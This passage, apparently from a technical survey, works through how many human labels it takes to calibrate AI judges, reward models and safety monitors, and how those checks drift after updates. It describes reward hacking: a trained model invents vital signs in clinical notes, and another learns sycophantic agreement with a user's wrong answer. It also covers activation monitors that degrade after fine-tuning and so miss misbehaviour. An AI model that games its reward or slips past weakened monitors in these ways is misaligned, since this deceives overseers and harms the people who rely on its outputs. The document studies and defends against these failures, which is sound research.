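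The researchers tested this on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. An analyst picked 500 features that appeared to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the features did predict the label, and the analyst could still build a good classifier.

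The formal guarantee needs far more labels than most teams have. Suppose a team wants to ask 100 questions and be 95% confident that every answer is within 10 points. Even with a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout labels. Using a fresh set of labels for each question would take about 41,500 in total. If the team fixed all 100 questions in advance, one set of 415 labels would be enough for all of them.

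The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so the method can work in practice with fewer labels than the theorem requires, but without its guarantee. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that worst-case bounds of this kind are often no better than splitting the sample. They instead calculate a confidence interval for the particular answers given, which can be far narrower than the worst-case bounds.

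### Reporting only pass or fail

A team that only wants one good judge can use a simpler method. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose that the holdout program report only whether each candidate passes, and that the analyst stop once one or a few candidates have passed. They note that the reusable holdout can quickly become unusable if the analyst submits many overfitted candidates, because each one uses up part of the budget.

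Suppose the team stops at the first pass. Every answer before that is "fail", so the team's sequence of candidates is effectively fixed in advance and the union bound applies. If a bad judge has a probability $q$ of passing, the chance that any of $k$ bad judges passes is at most $kq$.

For example, suppose a judge passes if it is right on at least 90% of the holdout labels, and the team wants at most a 5% chance of accepting one whose true accuracy is 80% or less. With 100 labels, the team can test up to eight candidate judges. With 200 labels, it can test about 470, and with 400, about a million.

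The number of candidates the team can test falls quickly if it continues after a pass, because there are then many possible sequences of answers. With 400 labels, a team that stops at its second pass can test about 1,400 candidates, and one that stops at its third can test about 180. If the program reported exact scores instead, each test would have 401 possible answers, and the same argument would cover only three tests. Overfitting would usually take more tests than this, but the team would have no guarantee.

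The method often rejects good judges, as one with a true accuracy of exactly 90% passes little more than half the time. Passing also doesn't give an unbiased estimate of a judge's accuracy, so Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small set of labels to estimate it.

The team with 200 transcripts could set aside 100 for these tests, and neither the people nor the models editing the rubric should see them. But only about ten of those 100 would be harmful, so passing the tests would show little about missed harm.

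### Why large public test sets have held up better

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork and colleagues cite competitions on the website Kaggle as evidence that reusing a test set can lead to overfitting. Entrants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on one test set, while a second, unused set decides the final result. Dwork and colleagues report that comparing the two sets of scores frequently reveals significant overfitting.

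Later studies were more reassuring. In 2019, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared the two sets of scores across more than 100 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The same year, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But gains on the old test set came with even larger gains on the new one, whereas overfitting through reuse would have made the new gains smaller. The researchers attributed the fall to slightly harder images.

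Small gold sets differ mainly in size from the 50,000 images that researchers usually use to test ImageNet models. If 1,000 models all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the highest measured accuracy would be about 80.6% on 50,000 images, but about 92% on 100 labelled transcripts.

People tuning a judge also tend to see more than Kaggle entrants, who get a score on hidden labels. Someone editing a rubric often reads the labelled cases and adds clauses to fix particular mistakes. An automated optimiser can do this hundreds of times in an afternoon, and training a model against the finished judge is an even more intensive search for the judge's weaknesses.

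## How many labels does a reward need before a model is trained on it?

A judge that is accurate on a model's current outputs can become inaccurate once the model trains against it. Training moves the model towards whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs that the judge overrates. A large, fresh gold set protects against overfitting to the labels, but it doesn't prevent this shift towards overrated outputs.

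Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's summaries contains an invented detail that makes it look more complete, and the judge gives these summaries one point more than the others. The judge is right about 99.9% of summaries, and a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including a bad one. A common idealisation of training multiplies the probability of each output by an exponential function of its reward:

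$$\pi_f(x) \propto \pi(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the base model produces output $x$, $f(x)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high-reward outputs. One extra point of reward for bad summaries multiplies the odds of producing one by $e^{\beta}$. The share of bad summaries therefore rises from 0.1% to 13% at a $\beta$ of 5, to 52% at 7 and to 96% at 10.

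The formula is the exact solution to a common training objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Real training only approximates this solution.

### Overoptimisation and the number of comparisons

Researchers call this problem overoptimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human labellers. The large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one. The score from the small model kept rising, but the score from the large model rose and then fell.

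One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For this method, the true gain followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers and $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from the base model's. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and disappears at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

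With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave better answers and less overoptimisation. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. The 2,000 figure comes from teaching human preferences to GPT-3-era models, so it is a poor guide to how many a current judge needs, because a current judge has already learned a lot about what people want.

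Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since derived one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $D$, the average true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the labels provide no information about any others. At best, the team can pick the best of those $2pM$ answers. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average.

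The returns from extra labels therefore diminish quickly. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million raises the ceiling from 3.9 standard deviations to 5.4. The useful amount of training also grows slowly, because letting the KL divergence go far beyond $\ln(pM)$ helps little, and $\ln(pM)$ is about 7 for 1,000 relevant comparisons and 14 for a million. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the labeller, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

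The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others. It describes a reward model that has too little information, but not a judge that consistently favors answers with invented details. Finding that kind of bias depends on which outputs a team labels as well as how many.

### Which outputs should people label?

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a team that already has a judge and can afford $n$ trusted labels. The team labels $n$ outputs, uses the labels to correct the judge, and then trains the model on the corrected judge. The regret is how much worse the trained model is than one trained on the true reward, counting the penalty for moving away from the base model. The researchers prove that

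$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\; C\; \mathrm{Var}_\rho(h - r).$$

Here $h$ is the true reward, $r$ is the corrected judge, and $\rho$ is the distribution from which the team drew the labelled outputs. The variance measures the corrected judge's remaining error on outputs like the labelled ones. It excludes any constant error, since adding the same number to every score doesn't affect training.

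The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between an output's probability after training and its probability in the labelling sample. The maximum is taken over the model trained on $r$, the model trained on $h$, and every model trained on a mixture of the two. In the proof, the regret is a weighted average of the judge's error variance across these models, with each variance measured on that model's own outputs. If one of these models produces an output $C$ times as often as it appears in the labelling sample, an error on that output can count up to $C$ times as much.

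In the summary example, training at a $\beta$ of 7 raises the share of bad summaries from 0.1% to 52%, so $C$ is over 500 for ordinary samples. If half of the labelled summaries were bad, $C$ would be at most 2.

The team doesn't know in advance which outputs are bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within some distance of the current judge. For each output, they calculate the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within that distance. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives what they call the envelope distribution, which has the smallest possible worst-case $C$.

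If $s$ is the probability of an output after training on the current judge, its value before rescaling is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\beta t(s)}}, \qquad t(s)=\min\left\{\frac{E}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\ S\right\},$$

where $E$ limits the typical size of the judge's error and $S$ limits the largest. To draw from this distribution, the team can:

1. Train a copy of the model on the uncorrected judge.
2. Generate outputs from the copy.
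3. Keep each output with a probability that is higher if the copy rarely produces it.
4. Label the outputs it kept.

The third step can be wasteful. In one simulation with only five possible outputs, the team would have to generate about 240,000 samples for each one it kept. The researchers propose training another model to produce envelope samples directly, but they have shown this only in small artificial settings.

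The assumption about distance is the weakest part of the theory, because a team usually can't check it. Even a rough estimate of $E$ takes labels, because the team has to compare the judge with the truth on some of the copy's outputs. The method also minimises an upper limit on the regret, and that limit may be much larger than the regret. Because the envelope over-represents unusual outputs by design, the plain average of its labels is a poor estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

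### Label counts when the bad outputs are rare

To count the labels needed, Dandapanthula and colleagues use a simple model with one good output and $K$ bad ones. The bad outputs are equally likely, with total probability $\varepsilon$, and the judge overrates all of them. Each label corrects only the score of the output it is given to, so the team has to find every bad output.

This is the coupon collector's problem. Collecting $K$ equally likely items takes about $K\ln K$ draws, because towards the end most draws repeat an item already collected. No sampling method can reliably do better than order $K\ln K$ labels, and envelope sampling achieves that order. Ordinary samples need order $(K/\varepsilon)\ln K$ labels, since only a share $\varepsilon$ of them are bad. If there are 100 bad outputs with a total probability of 1%, finding them all takes on average about 520 labels with an evenly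 spread envelope and 52,000 with ordinary samples.

Both figures are pessimistic for a team that edits a rubric, because the team needs to see each kind of flaw only once. One example of an invented detail, for instance, can lead to a rule against all of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that occurs in one summary in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 ordinary samples. Once training on the uncorrected judge has raised the flaw's share to 52%, five samples are enough.

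### Eight labels for a judge of clinical notes

In the main experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a larger model, Qwen3-8B, scored the notes for completeness. Its rubric gave credit for documented vital signs whether or not they were real. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. But the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and a heart rate of 72, and Qwen3-8B gave it full marks.

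GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians and labelled eight notes for each version of the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the rubric to fix the disagreements in those eight notes, and the researchers trained the note-writing model on the result. They repeated the whole process three times. After 128 training updates, the averages were:

| | Untrained model | Trained, ordinary labels | Trained, envelope labels |
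|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Terra (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness, rated by the original judge (0 to 1) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

After 32 updates, both trained models had a rate of just 0.5%, so a short trial run would not have revealed the problem.

If 1.6% of ordinary notes have this flaw, a sample of eight has a 12% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would take 186 labels. Ordinary labels did reveal milder inventions, though. In one repetition, the rubric based on them warned against inferring particular readings from a remark that vital signs were normal. But it only reduced or capped the score, while the rubrics based on envelope labels gave zero for invented numbers. The envelope samples seem to have helped partly by showing how severe the problem could get.

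The size of the effect is uncertain. The 19.8% is 38 of 192 notes, 26 of them from one of the three repetitions, and its 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 42.2%. When the researchers kept the rubrics from one repetition and trained on each twice more with different random seeds, for 64 updates, the gap was much smaller, at 15 of 128 notes with ordinary labels and 10 of 128 with envelope labels. But the gap was larger in a single run with older models and 1,600 notes per version, at 17.4% with ordinary labels and 0.2% with envelope labels.

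Envelope labels prevented the damage, but training on the corrected judge did not clearly improve quality over the untrained model. Physicians might also have objected to different things in the notes than GPT-5.6 Terra did.

### Correcting a sycophantic judge

In the second, more artificial experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered 58 trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only between the right answer and the user's. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Because each question had only two possible answers, the researchers could calculate the effect of idealised training exactly instead of training a model.

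The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and training on the uncorrected judge would have raised this to 37.7%. After 256 ordinary labels the error was still 33.5%, but after 256 envelope labels it was 2.1%. Labeling all 116 answers at least once took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary ones. The ratio of about 30 is close to the $1/\varepsilon$ that the simple model predicts for an error rate of 3.1%.

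The 256 labels average about 4.4 per question. Each label corrected only one answer, so a longer list of questions would need proportionally more labels. A single rubric rule against rewarding false agreement might have fixed all 58 questions at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence about where to look for a judge's mistakes, but not about how many labels it takes to remove sycophancy from a real reward.

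### Fresh labels between rounds of training

The usual defence against overoptimisation is to alternate between labelling and training. People label outputs from the newly trained model, the team updates the reward, and the model trains again. This also provides labels for the kinds of outputs the model is moving towards, without the team having to calculate an envelope.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested one round of this without the reweighting in the third step, labelling outputs from the copy trained on the uncorrected judge. With these labels, 1 of 192 clinical notes had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, compared with 4 for envelope labels and 29 for ordinary ones. In the trivia task, the error after 256 labels was 4.8%, compared with 2.1% for the envelope. Most of the benefit therefore came from simply labelling a trained model's outputs.

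One round is not enough when a judge overrates several flaws by different amounts. In one simulation, four bad outputs together made up 1% of the base model's outputs, and the judge scored them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, while good outputs scored 0. At a $\beta$ of 2, the trained copy produced the first about 400 times as often as the second and 22,000 times as often as the third. Labels on the copy's outputs corrected the first flaw but left nearly all of the regret. With 64 envelope labels, almost all of the regret disappeared.

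More rounds would also solve this. By the exponential formula, the first flaw would make up almost all outputs in the first round, the second flaw 96% in the second round, and the third flaw 49% in the third. The fourth flaw would make up only 5% in the fourth round, so it would take 61 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The total is about 70 labels, about as many as the envelope needs, but this approach takes five training runs instead of two. Relabelling makes sense for a team that has to retrain its model regularly anyway. The envelope might suit a team planning a single expensive run.

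Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated several rounds of RLHF with a reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank with each round as the proxy reward came closer to the true one, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and overoptimisation never disappeared. Starting each round from the base model was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the model could improve.

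### How labels grow with the number of weights

When several scores feed one reward, as in the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, the team also has to weight them. The number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Suppose a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of scores into a probability, has the right form to predict people's yes/no verdicts. If the team fits $k$ numbers to $n$ independent labels, the average log loss on new cases is higher than the best possible by about

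$$\frac{k}{2n}.$$

Keeping this excess to 0.01 takes 50 labels per fitted number, or 100 for two numbers and 1,000 for a rubric with 20 separately weighted criteria.

That rule covers new cases from the same source as the labelled ones, and training changes the source. The risk is greatest when two scores usually move together. If scores for length and thoroughness have a correlation of 0.95, estimating their separate weights takes about ten times as many labels as it would if they were uncorrelated. The split hardly matters on ordinary answers, because almost any split gives similar totals. But it matters a lot once a model in training makes its answers longer without making them more thorough. Labels are most useful here on answers where the two scores disagree.

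Aouad and colleagues describe a related 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for rewards that are weighted sums. The estimated weights approach the right ones with enough comparisons, but a model trained on the estimates can still fail. Training on a pessimistic version of the estimate succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant outputs well enough.

Adding a score learned from too few labels can also make a reward worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined a reward model trained on plentiful preference data with a second one that scored attributes such as helpfulness and correctness, for which labels are scarce. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the combination did worse than a reward model trained only on preferences. Training one network to produce both kinds of score worked better, because the preference data then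 improved the attribute scores too.

### A two-number correction to a judge's probabilities

The smallest useful fit adjusts the scale of a single judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a 27-billion-parameter model that gives a probability $p$ that an answer to a maths problem is correct. They corrected it with

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+b)}}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

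In tests on fixed datasets, about 100 labels were enough to fit the correction's parameters, $a$ and $b$. The correction used for training was fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four models other than the one being trained. This gave an $a$ of 1.04 and a $b$ of −0.56, which lowers a probability of 80% to 71%. The correction was then frozen, and the small model Qwen3-1.7B was trained on its output.

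| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random reward | 72.8% |
| Same-sized judge without the special training, also calibrated | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key without seeing any reference answers, and the researchers found no sign of reward hacking over 100 training steps. But they did not train on the uncorrected judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 1,024 labels contributed. A correction with a positive $a$ never changes the order of two answers, so a judge that prefers a wrong answer to a right one still does after the correction. A two-number fit can make the judge's confidence more realistic, but it can't remove the rare mistakes that envelope sampling is meant to find.

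The correction also worked less well on harder problems. The researchers trained a second model only on problems that the base model mostly failed. On these, the judge's average probability that an answer was correct was 28%, but only 17% of answers were correct. The trained model reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training used the answer key, but each was run only once, so the gap could be chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the correction on about 100 labelled hard answers, but have not yet tried it.

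### What small calibration samples achieved with several weights

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, fitted a weight for each of several scores and used the weighted total to choose among candidate answers, without training the model that wrote them. The total can be written as a product of probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight:

$$\pi_w(x) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

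A negative weight reverses a score. In a test on science questions with pictures, the researchers paired a model with an artificial judge whose accuracy they could set. When they set it below 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the fitted weight turned negative, so the judge's errors became useful information.

In a second test, four small language models each scored answers to school maths problems, and the researchers fitted four weights on 200 calibration questions. The table compares the results with the best simple rule, either one model's score or a plain sum of all four.

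| Model that wrote the answers | Random answer | Best simple rule | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Fitting added about one to three points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. The 200 questions also involved far more than 200 labels, possibly as many as 40,000, because each question had up to 200 candidate answers and the method requires each one to be marked right or wrong. In maths, an answer key does this automatically, but people would have to read every answer if the reward were for honesty or tact.

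Wang and colleagues also tried a shortcut that calculates the weights from the scores' averages and correlations. It came close to the fitted weights for Qwen3-0.6B. For Gemma-3-1B, where some combinations of scores barely varied, it gave 43.4%, slightly worse than picking an answer at random.

A large set of labels can still cover too narrow a range of cases. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot choose among up to 75 candidate movements at each decision. A verifier with deliberately added errors scored each movement for safety and for progress on the task. For two kinds of error, the researchers fitted the weights on these two scores using 90 decisions, which required 6,750 error-free scores from a simulator. All 90 decisions came from just three tasks, so the number of independent cases was closer to three.

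When the verifier overestimated how strongly the robot arm would respond, the fitted weights raised safe completion from 34 to 43 of 50 attempts in one group of tasks near human hands, but only from 52.3% to 53.9% across all 57 tasks outside the calibration set. When the verifier underestimated the response, the fitted weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised safety violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. The fitted weights also affected how decisive the choice between candidates was, so not all of these changes come from the balance between safety and progress.

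A third kind of error was noise in the predicted positions of objects. For this error, the researchers fitted the weights on all 60 tasks and tested them on the same tasks. The fit gave safety a weight of zero, and violations rose slightly, from 8.5% to 9.2%. Giving safety absolute priority would not have solved the problem either. When Khattar and colleagues considered only movements that the verifier predicted to be safe and picked the one with the most progress, unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates.

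## Does the tuning still hold when inputs, models or judges change?

Every correction and threshold so far depends on the labelled cases resembling the ones the team meets later. That can stop being true when users bring new kinds of work, harm becomes more or less common, or an update changes what a score means. These changes make different settings less reliable, and the team can't detect some of them until people label new cases.

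### What the team can see without labels

Suppose coding sessions grow from a tenth of an agent's traffic to half, but a coding session with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The team can detect it without labels by comparing recent inputs with those in the calibration set. The shift can still raise the false-alarm rate, as probably happened when Gao's monitors were used on unfamiliar user tasks.

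When the base rate changes (label shift), harmful sessions become more or less common, but each kind of session looks the same as before. A threshold set for a given false-alarm rate still holds, because that rate depends only on harmless sessions. The share of sessions the judge flags does change, and the team can see that without labels.

An update can also change how scores relate to the truth. A new version of an agent may misbehave in ways the monitor rarely catches, or a new version of a judge may grade more leniently. Training a model against a judge can have the same effect. A team with only unlabelled data can mistake this kind of change for an improvement. In the 200-transcript example, the model flags 12.5% of sessions when 10% are harmful. If an update to the agent halves the model's sensitivity from 80% to 40% and the harm rate stays the same, the model will flag only 8.5%. Rogan-Gladen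 with the old error rates then gives a harm rate of 4.7%, so the team would think that misbehaviour had halved, although 10% of sessions are still harmful.

### When the base rate moves

Take the judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, and suppose the team calibrates it on answers of which 50% are correct. The judge passes 60% of them, so plain PPI subtracts 10 points from its pass rate. The team then uses the same correction on a better model, which gets 90% right. The judge passes

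$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84\%$$

of the new answers, and PPI reports 74%. The judge now understates the true rate by 6 points, so subtracting 10 makes the estimate worse. Rogan-Gladen gives $(0.84+0.7-1)/0.6$, which is exactly 90%.

The table shows what each method would report on average in this case and two others.

| | Calibrated at 50%, used at 90% | Calibrated at 25%, used at 50% | Calibrated at 75%, used at 50% |
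|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 84% | 60% | 60% |
| Old human labels alone | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Plain PPI | 74% | 40% | 60% |
| Tuned PPI | 65% | 32% | 66% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The last two columns show the extremes of a simulation by Lee and colleagues, who fixed the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. They averaged results over 10,000 runs with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased across the whole range.

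When the true rate changes, the plain PPI estimate moves by only a share $J$ of the change, here 60%. The tuned PPI estimate moves by a share $\rho^2$, here 37.5% when half of the calibration answers are correct. Tuned PPI relies heavily on the old human average, which is why it saves the most labels when nothing has changed and why it responds so weakly when the rate does change.

Rogan-Gladen's estimates are noisier, however, so it is not always the better choice under a shift. With this judge, 200 labels and a calibration rate of 50%, tuned PPI has the smaller typical error until the true rate moves by five or six percentage points. A fresh random sample of labels removes the problem for both versions of PPI.

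Rogan-Gladen also fails if the judge's error rates change. If sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in the first example, the judge passes 75% of answers and the corrected estimate is also 75%, although 90% are correct. In general, a fall of $\Delta$ in sensitivity lowers the estimate by $\theta\Delta/J$, and grading more answers doesn't reduce this error. Lee and colleagues warn that error rates can depend on the length or style of answers and on the type of prompt, so they can change even if the judge stays the same. A better model may also make subtler mistakes, so specificity would fall as the true rate rises.

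One suggested remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correct each group's result, and combine the corrected results, weighting each by its group's current share. This requires separate labels for each group.

### Reweighting old labels

When the mix of inputs has changed, a team can give more weight to labelled cases of the kinds that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked this out for conformal methods. Each case gets a weight $w_i$ proportional to how common its kind is now, divided by how common it was in the calibration set. For a false-alarm threshold, the rule $(k+1)/(n+1)\le\alpha$ becomes

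$$\frac{\sum_{i\in A} w_i + w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w_{\text{new}}} \le \alpha,$$

where $A$ contains the labelled harmless sessions that score above the threshold, and $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the session that the monitor is about to check.

Suppose 20 of 200 labelled harmless sessions involve coding, and coding then grows from 10% to about 53% of harmless traffic. Each coding session now needs ten times the weight of any other. A common rule of thumb gives the number of equally weighted labels that the set is worth:

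$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(20\times 10 + 180)^2}{20\times 10^2 + 180} \approx 66$$

The labels are now only a third as useful to the team. With a 5% target, the team must set the threshold for the next coding session high enough that none of the 20 labelled coding sessions, and at most nine of the other 180, would raise an alarm.

The number of extra labels needed depends on which sessions the team labels. Labelling 180 more coding sessions would make the set match the new mix exactly, so all 380 labels would count fully. If the team instead sampled from the old mix, it would need about 400 more labels just to get back to an effective sample size of 200.

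Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Their intervals were meant to contain 90% of new values, and they did until the researchers changed the mix of test cases, which lowered the figure to 82%. Weighting raised the average back to 91%, though results varied more from run to run.

The researchers created the shift, so they knew the right weights. A team would have to estimate them from a lot of unlabelled traffic. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and true labels is unchanged. It can't help with a kind of session that is missing from the calibration set, because there is nothing to reweight.

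### How far a guarantee can slip

A team that doesn't know what has changed can still put an upper limit on the damage if it knows how much has changed. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the scores of harmless sessions have moved by 0.05, the share above any fixed threshold has risen by at most 5 percentage points. A threshold set for 5% false alarms could therefore flag up to 10% of harmless sessions on average. A larger calibration set from the old distribution would not lower this limit by much.

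Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound, which also covers labels collected at different times. If the cases are independent and the team fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each in advance, the expected error rate exceeds its target by at most

$$\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the distribution that produced case $i$ and today's. The weights here don't correct for a known change. They reduce the influence of old cases, which are more likely to be out of date. In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the same approach extends to the broader family of losses in conformal risk control.

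Suppose a team has labelled 20 harmless sessions a week for 50 weeks, and scores drift by a distance of 0.01 each week.

| Weight lost per week of age | Largest possible rise in the error rate | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 points | 1,000 |
| 20% | 10 points | 180 |
| 50% | 4 points | 60 |

These are worst cases, and the true rise may be far smaller. The bound is still too loose to certify a 5% target here, but it shows why a full year of labels may be less useful than just the last few weeks' labels. If nothing has drifted, the weighted method's guarantee still holds and the team loses only precision.

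When nearly all traffic is harmless, the team can estimate the distance for false alarms from unlabelled scores, but not the distance for misses, because the few harmful sessions barely affect the overall distribution. The team can also adjust the threshold automatically as feedback arrives.

### Monitors reused after a model update

Probes are especially vulnerable to model updates because they read internal activations, which any change to the model's weights can alter. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes.

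Probe AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. It fell that much in 43% of tests after fine-tuning with small added weight matrices (LoRA), and in 54% when the underlying model was also quantised. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models ended up with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

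The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Large drops occurred in 57% of tests for personal information but only 8% for refusal. A small fall in AUROC could also come with a larger loss in detection at a strict threshold. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the median share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

The 2,520 tests come from only 84 combinations of model, probe and update, each repeated across layers and training samples, so the percentages are rough at best. The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite this imprecision, and it appeared in both models.

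Most of the lost performance was recoverable. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. With this map, the old probes recovered at least half of their lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair, and the probes for personal information and harmful requests typically returned to about their original level.

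Checking the repair took no new human labels either, because these probes classify prompts, and a harmful request is still harmful after a model update. But when a team monitors an agent's conduct, the updated agent produces new transcripts, and labels on the old transcripts don't show how well the monitor handles the new ones.

### Judges that change

A judge accessed through a commercial interface can change without notice. *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of bias in compressed models, had judges re-score 150 answers a day after the first scoring. A Gemini judge changed some of its labels although the researchers had changed nothing. When deciding whether an answer endorsed a biased view, a Claude judge matched its earlier decision 95.3% of the time. The researchers made Claude their main judge and kept the Gemini software at one version. Re-scoring needs no human labels because it compares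 a judge's new labels with its earlier ones.

Planned updates can do more damage. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation. A new threshold can largely correct for this.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single adjustment to the old scores can reproduce the new ones.
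- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each, but its scores were nearly useless for choosing between them.

Gemma 4 was much better than its predecessor at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so an update can improve a judge and still make its old threshold wrong.

Zhang and Yang propose testing each new version of the judge on 48 fixed cases, some known to be sound or flawed, which takes about 200 calls. They would reject the new version if it gives more than half of the cases the same score, or if it barely separates sound from flawed cases. If the old and new versions' rankings agree with each other less than each version's rankings agree across repeat runs, they would re-score everything or keep the old judge. If more than 10% of cases cross the pass mark, they would recalibrate. They put the smallest workable set at about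 24 cases.

They set these cut-offs after seeing much of their data, then tested them on two new pairs of judges. When the judge changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the 48 fixed cases crossed the pass mark, which correctly triggered recalibration. But in the wider pool of proposals, 33% crossed it, and recalibrating on the fixed cases lowered this only to 19%. A set of 48 cases can therefore be enough to detect a change of judge but not to correct for it.

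### Did the system change, or the judge?

When average scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of "anchors", old outputs that people have already labelled. At every fifth incoming item, the current judge also re-scores a randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their labels never change, so the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels can change only if the judge changes.

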